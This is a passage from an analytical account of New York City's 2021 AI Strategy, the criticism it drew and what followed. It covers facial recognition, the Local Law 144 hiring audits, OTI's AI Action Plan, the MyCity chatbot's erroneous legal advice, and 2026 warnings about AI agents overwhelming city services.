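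The design had other merits. The formula is public and simple enough for someone to recalculate a score by hand in court. The paperwork includes the information behind each score, so people can correct errors or depart from the recommendation. The city also gives people who score badly extra help with returning to court.

### What the office left out and what it promised

The AI Strategy does not cover subjects outside a city's reach, such as military uses, international policy and the regulation of large consumer internet platforms. The office also excluded physical robots, as too complex to cover, and artificial general intelligence, which it described as an attempt to "fully emulate a person" and called "still theoretical".

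That was a common view in 2021, and a mayor could do little about such research anyway. But the office's description of AI soon looked narrow, because the primer concentrates on models that learn a single task from labelled examples, while ChatGPT could attempt many unrelated tasks. A city can test a billing model against old bills, but no set of test questions covers everything residents might ask a chatbot. The advice to keep monitoring a system after launch has held up better, since an agency can't foresee all of those questions.

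The office ended with five next steps for the city:

- It would write shared guidance on common data problems and improve its data standards.
- Agencies that already used AI would share their lessons, and several agencies would review how to apply the AI Strategy to their own work.
- It would consult the public, train staff and look for policies to test by experiment.
- Agencies with experience of research partnerships would design a common approach to them.
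- It would study AI's effect on local jobs and do more to protect residents' digital rights.

The concern about jobs was partly about inequality. The office cited a 2021 analysis by the Center for an Urban Future, a New York think tank, in which Hispanic workers made up 24.4% of the workforce but held 41.4% of the jobs easiest to automate.

The office attached no deadlines or budgets to these steps, and many of them committed the city only to holding meetings or exploring options. A legal notice at the front reserved the city's right to postpone, cancel or amend the AI Strategy at any time. De Blasio had about eleven weeks left as mayor when the strategy was published.

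### Farmer on AI outside City Hall

Farmer had some experience with the international questions that the AI Strategy left out. As an adjunct professor at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, Farmer advised the United States Mission to the United Nations on how the Security Council should address the risks of AI.

This was probably the student project in Columbia SIPA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from spring 2019, just before Farmer became CTO. The university's summary does not name the adviser, but the client and subject match. The mission wanted a report that would help it put AI on the Security Council's agenda. The students examined threats to politics, warfare and the economy, and possible benefits for humanitarian relief and peacekeeping, and recommended three options for limiting the dangers. The mission could then use their work to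 draft a resolution or statement for the American presidency of the Council, due to begin that December. Even if Farmer was the adviser, the recommendations were the students' and cannot be taken as Farmer's own views.

While working at WeLink after he left City Hall, Farmer joined a University of Pennsylvania panel on AI in cities with officials from Boston and San Antonio. The panelists discussed what excited and worried them about AI, at a time when technology leaders were calling for regulation. Penn IUR's published recap covers the theme and the speakers, but not what each of them said.

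## Objections to the AI Strategy and what happened afterwards

The AI Strategy drew criticism within a day, first over the police and then over its lack of binding rules. Later events also raised doubts about whether a plan from a departing administration could last and whether Farmer's office had prepared the city for the right kind of AI.

### Facial recognition and the police

The sharpest criticism came from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group that campaigns and sues over government surveillance. S.T.O.P. (2021) complained that the office had left out documented abuses of facial recognition and other AI by the New York Police Department. Its executive director, Albert Fox Cahn, called the AI Strategy "far more focused on good PR than good government." The group wanted the City Council and the state legislature to ban all government use of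 facial recognition.

The charge of omission is mostly accurate. The AI Strategy, published by Farmer's office, says that the police use facial recognition to identify suspects and other systems to detect patterns in crime, and it identifies the NYPD as one of the agencies with algorithmic tools. But it warns that its examples of AI in use "do not evaluate or discuss the impacts of these uses", and it describes no case in which a police system went wrong.

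The office noted in a footnote to the primer that facial recognition systems had performed poorly on dark-skinned people, especially women, and that more representative training data seemed to help. But it did not ask whether the NYPD's software had the same fault. It wrote more than two pages about the release score used in the criminal courts, including its racial disparities, but only a clause about police facial recognition. The office had interviewed the NYPD and did not list S.T.O.P. among the groups it consulted.

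The NYPD said on its website that no one had ever been arrested solely because of a facial recognition search, according to Wray (2021), in *New York launches strategy for ethical AI*. Wray asked the city for comment but printed no reply, and the city seems not to have responded publicly to S.T.O.P. Police officials had earlier resisted a City Council bill to make the NYPD reveal more about its surveillance tools, suggesting that it would "help criminals and terrorists", according to Richardson (2019), in *Confronting Black Boxes*.

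A false match can do harm even when it isn't the only evidence, so the statement about arrests is less reassuring than it sounds. If the software picks out a man who merely looks like a robber, and detectives show his photograph to the victim, the victim may well choose him because of the same resemblance. The police then have two pieces of evidence against him that come from the same mistake.

According to S.T.O.P., the NYPD used the software more than 10,000 times a year. If the department published, by race, how many searches gave a false match and how many of those led to an arrest, outsiders could judge both the group's claim of bias and the department's assurance. S.T.O.P. requested records on accuracy and bias, and sued in July 2021 after the NYPD refused the whole request.

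S.T.O.P. was right about the omission. Its further claim that the document was "hiding" the harm is harder to support, because the office named the technology and had no power to make the police hand over records. But the office could at least have told readers that the evidence was missing.

### Guidance or binding rules

Deffenbaugh wrote in Crain's New York Business that the AI Strategy "stops short of recommending any direct policies." The article's headline, *To stem abuse, city launches regulations for an artificial intelligence–powered New York*, was wrong because the city had launched no regulations.

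This was deliberate. The office thought AI regulation was at an early stage and that the city should proceed "in a measured way" because rules could have harmful side effects. It pointed out that laws already existed for problems such as discrimination in hiring, and suggested giving the agencies that enforce them more technical expertise.

Many advocates had already lost patience with this approach. In December 2019, the AI Now Institute published *Confronting Black Boxes*, a "shadow report" (an outsiders' account of an official inquiry) on the city's task force on automated decision systems. More than 20 organisations endorsed it, including S.T.O.P., the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. Meredith Whittaker, who had sat on the task force, also endorsed it.

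Richardson traced the dispute to August 2017, when Council Member James Vacca proposed a much stronger law. Vacca had been unable to answer constituents' questions about decisions agencies made with algorithms. His bill would have made agencies publish the source code of such systems and let the public test them. By December the Council had replaced the code requirement with a task force.

Source code alone might not have helped Vacca's constituents much, because a machine-learning system's behaviour also depends on its training data. The right to test the systems, which they also lost, would probably have been more useful.

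The task force then did little to involve them. Its website opened in November 2018 with only a description and a contact page, and did not list all the members until February 2019. The task force held two public forums that spring and three community meetings over the summer, but did not announce the community meetings on its website. The shadow report called for procedures for each of the law's six questions, with further recommendations for particular agencies.

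The city's main answer was its Algorithms Officer, Alex Foard, whose first list of sixteen tools came out in 2021. The Office of the CTO called it the first report of its kind in the United States. The list covered nine agencies and offices, including the police, fire, correction, education and social services departments. The order that required the reporting covered nearly 100.

Sixteen tools is a small number for a government of that size. Perhaps few agencies used such software, or perhaps the definition was too narrow. The AI Strategy gives some reason to suspect the definition. Its map of city agencies does not mark the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice as having reported a tool, although the office had helped update the release score that judges see. This may be because a nonprofit runs the score, but the score affects whether people go to jail. An independent inventory that applied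 one definition to every agency and its contractors would show how much the first list missed.

The Council later made the reporting compulsory through Local Law 35 of 2022, which requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. A new mayor therefore cannot end the practice by abolishing a post. However, the reports do not have to show that the tools are fair.

### The hiring law

Local Law 144 of 2021 was a better test of binding rules. It covers software that private employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor to check the software for bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

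The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it passes 60% of men and 45% of women, for example, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.75. A low ratio is a warning sign, but the law doesn't ban tools for having one. The law relies on publicity and existing laws against discrimination.

Industry and civil rights groups objected to the original bill. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2020) argued that hiring algorithms often reduce bias, and that the bill did nothing about the unconscious bias of human recruiters. Civil rights and labour organisations warned in a letter published by the civic technology group BetaNYC (2020) that the wording could be "counterproductive". They wanted employers and vendors to measure unequal effects, correct them and consider less discriminatory alternatives.

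In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now's Testimony to New York City Council on ADS* (2020), Sarah Myers West said vendors regard employers, rather than workers, as their customers. Some offered to pay an employer's legal costs if their tools caused trouble. In an April 2021 letter published by S.T.O.P. (2021), labour and civil society groups asked for a complete moratorium on the tools instead of audits.

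Farmer's office does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. Its general preference for a measured approach could have led it to support or oppose it. Audits are a mild form of regulation, and the office wanted people to test AI systems for bias. The Council passed the bill on 10 November 2021, four weeks after the AI Strategy came out, and de Blasio returned it unsigned on 13 December, according to New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021).

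Visible compliance has been poor. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The websites alone cannot show whether the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such software, and the law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

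The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits city agencies, examined the enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The law made some employers publish audits, which voluntary guidance might not have done. But its results are weak evidence that binding rules protect job applicants, and they partly support the civil rights groups' doubts about the bill. Inspectors could settle the question only with access to employers' software and hiring records, which would show which employers the law covers and whether audits led any of them to change or drop a biased tool.

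### Whether the work outlasted its authors

Mayor Adams merged the city's technology offices into OTI in January 2022, about three months after the AI Strategy came out. The new agency took over AI from both Farmer's office and the Algorithms Officer and, unlike Farmer, had the authority to set technology policy for the whole city. The AI Strategy had not proposed a merger, although complaints about the city's divided authority were common by then.

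The new structure did not immediately produce new rules. In February 2023 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that criticised "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI in city agencies, according to City & State (2026). For example, the local newspaper Forum reported that the Department of Buildings let private inspectors use AI to look for defects in the façades of buildings over six storeys, in addition to the required hands-on inspection. The department did not make inspectors report whether they had used AI, so if the software missed a certain type of crack, it would not know which buildings to check again.

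In October 2023, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) published *The New York City Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, which had 37 actions and, unlike the AI Strategy, set deadlines. Within three months, OTI was to set up a steering committee, agree on principles and give agencies guidance on generative AI, which produces text and images. It had six months to sort the city's AI projects into types.

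This plan builds most clearly on Farmer's work. OTI listed the AI Strategy and its primer among the city's "foundational efforts" and used the interviews that Farmer's office had conducted. Farmer's office had defined AI as an "umbrella term" for technologies that make "predictions, inferences, recommendations, or decisions with data". OTI kept most of this wording and added rankings and a list of techniques.

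Other parts only resemble the AI Strategy. OTI promised to monitor systems after launch, train staff, consult the public and bring in specialists for limited periods, all of which Farmer's office had favoured. But OTI had also interviewed more than fifty city employees and cited newer federal frameworks with similar advice, and DiNapoli's audit had given it a more urgent reason to work on governance. It is hard to say which of these led to the promises. The promise to expand public reporting built more directly on the Algorithms Officer's lists.

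OTI also left parts of Farmer's agenda out of the plan: data quality, jobs and the private use of AI. It said that other city teams were working on them. The main AI plan therefore no longer covered the data repairs that Farmer had wanted first.

### The MyCity chatbot

Also in October 2023, the city launched a chatbot for business owners on MyCity, its online portal for public services. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was giving advice that would break the law if followed. The chatbot's answers stated that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in New York.

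The chatbot had little to do with the AI Strategy, which Farmer's office wrote before such products were common, but the primer's advice to test a system and weigh its possible errors still applied. Wrong answers about wages and tenants' rights were an obvious danger for a business chatbot, and officials could have tested for them. OTI did not have to finish its guidance to agencies on generative AI until three months after it published the plan, so the city released the chatbot to the public before that guidance was due.

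OTI's wider authority did not prevent problems with the portal as a whole. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's* MyCity system concluded that OTI had managed both the project and its contracts poorly. The city had spent $100 million on the portal, and OTI wanted another $81 million in the 2026 budget.

### The follow-up audit

OTI did keep its promise to report on its plan every year, and published its second update, the *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report*, in October 2025. A month later the Council passed the GUARD Act, a set of bills that created an office to oversee agencies' algorithms and required a public inventory of their AI tools, according to BABL AI's *New York City Provides Update on AI Action Plan*. BABL AI sells audits of AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in stricter oversight. The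 act brought the city closer to what the shadow report's contributors had wanted, though there is no evidence that the AI Strategy led to it.

On 27 August 2026 the state comptroller published a follow-up to the 2023 audit. Smart Cities Dive reported that OTI had only "partially implemented" each of the audit's three recommendations, which were to adopt a single framework for AI, find the gaps in existing policy and put effective rules in place. OTI still had to finish its requirements for approving AI tools, its procedures for data quality and for monitoring accuracy and bias, and its definition of acceptable use.

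Farmer's office had asked for some of the same things almost five years earlier, including better data and regular checks on systems in use. Its ideas therefore outlasted its staff, but the city was slow to turn them into working procedures. The audit measured OTI's progress against the state's recommendations rather than Farmer's, so it can't show how much of the AI Strategy the city carried out. That would require checking whether each of the five next steps from 2021 led to a finished policy, a budget or a changed system. By July 2026 the city had another mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and another chief technology officer, Lisa Gelobter.

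### Preparing for stronger AI

Farmer's office had focused on how AI affected city services, jobs and discrimination, and treated human-like AI as theoretical. In September 2026 the city's comptroller, Mark Levine, who had sponsored the hiring bill as a Council member, made a much more urgent case. Levine (2026) argued in *NYC Is Not Ready for the AI That's Already Here* that the city would face great disruption "even if AI advancement were to stop now", because few people and organisations were using the most advanced features of existing systems. He expected much more capable systems to follow.

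Levine also warned about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. City government assumes that each complaint, application or legal claim takes a person some time, which limits how many arrive, but an agent can write them almost for free. He said the city's systems, some of which run on mainframe computers from the 1980s, could not cope if agents began to file requests for public records, apply for benefits or call 911 in large numbers.

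Farmer's office had discussed attacks on AI systems, such as extracting private data from a trained model or tampering with the shared software used to build it. Levine worried instead about AI that can carry out complex attacks faster than people can respond. Levine wrote that the city had strong defences against current threats but had not hardened its payment and accounting systems against such AI.

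Levine also feared for the budget. The city's $2 billion rainy day fund would cover about six days of spending under its $126 billion budget. A fall in AI shares could cut tax revenue, and automation could put many office workers out of work when the city had no money set aside to support or retrain them. Farmer's office had proposed collecting data on AI and local jobs, while Levine wanted the city to be ready for large losses.

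The narrower scope still has a good defence. The harms that Farmer's office described, such as a biased lending model or a hospital program that misses sick patients, were already happening in 2021, and agencies could act on them. A 116-page document about superintelligence would have been of little use to a city housing official. Levine also left the most extreme dangers to others, calling on Congress to set strict safeguards and on the United States to seek common safety measures with China.

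Levine and Farmer also agree on a good deal. Levine's complaint about old computers is close to Farmer's point about fixing the data first. Levine wanted New Yorkers to be able to apply for food benefits by speaking into a phone in any language, which fits well with Farmer's ideas about translation and access.

The main gap in the AI Strategy is that it treated AI mostly as something an agency buys or builds, and so can test, monitor and switch off, but the city cannot switch off an AI agent that belongs to someone else. Farmer's office could hardly have foreseen the details in 2021, but it had promised to review the AI Strategy regularly, and a review should have caught this sort of change. OTI's 2023 plan did not fill the gap because it dealt only with the city's own use of AI.

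Levine's evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others. AI systems had already carried out complex cyberattacks, but Levine did not say how many requests AI agents had sent to the city. Levine acknowledged that layoffs in New York had not risen significantly. Hiring had slowed, and among people aged 22 to 27, college graduates had a higher unemployment rate than those without a degree. AI may be part of the reason, but a weak market for office jobs could have other causes.

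The city could test much of this without waiting for stronger AI. It could count the requests that agents already send, simulate a tenfold rise in benefit applications, and hire security experts to attack a copy of its payment system with the best available models.
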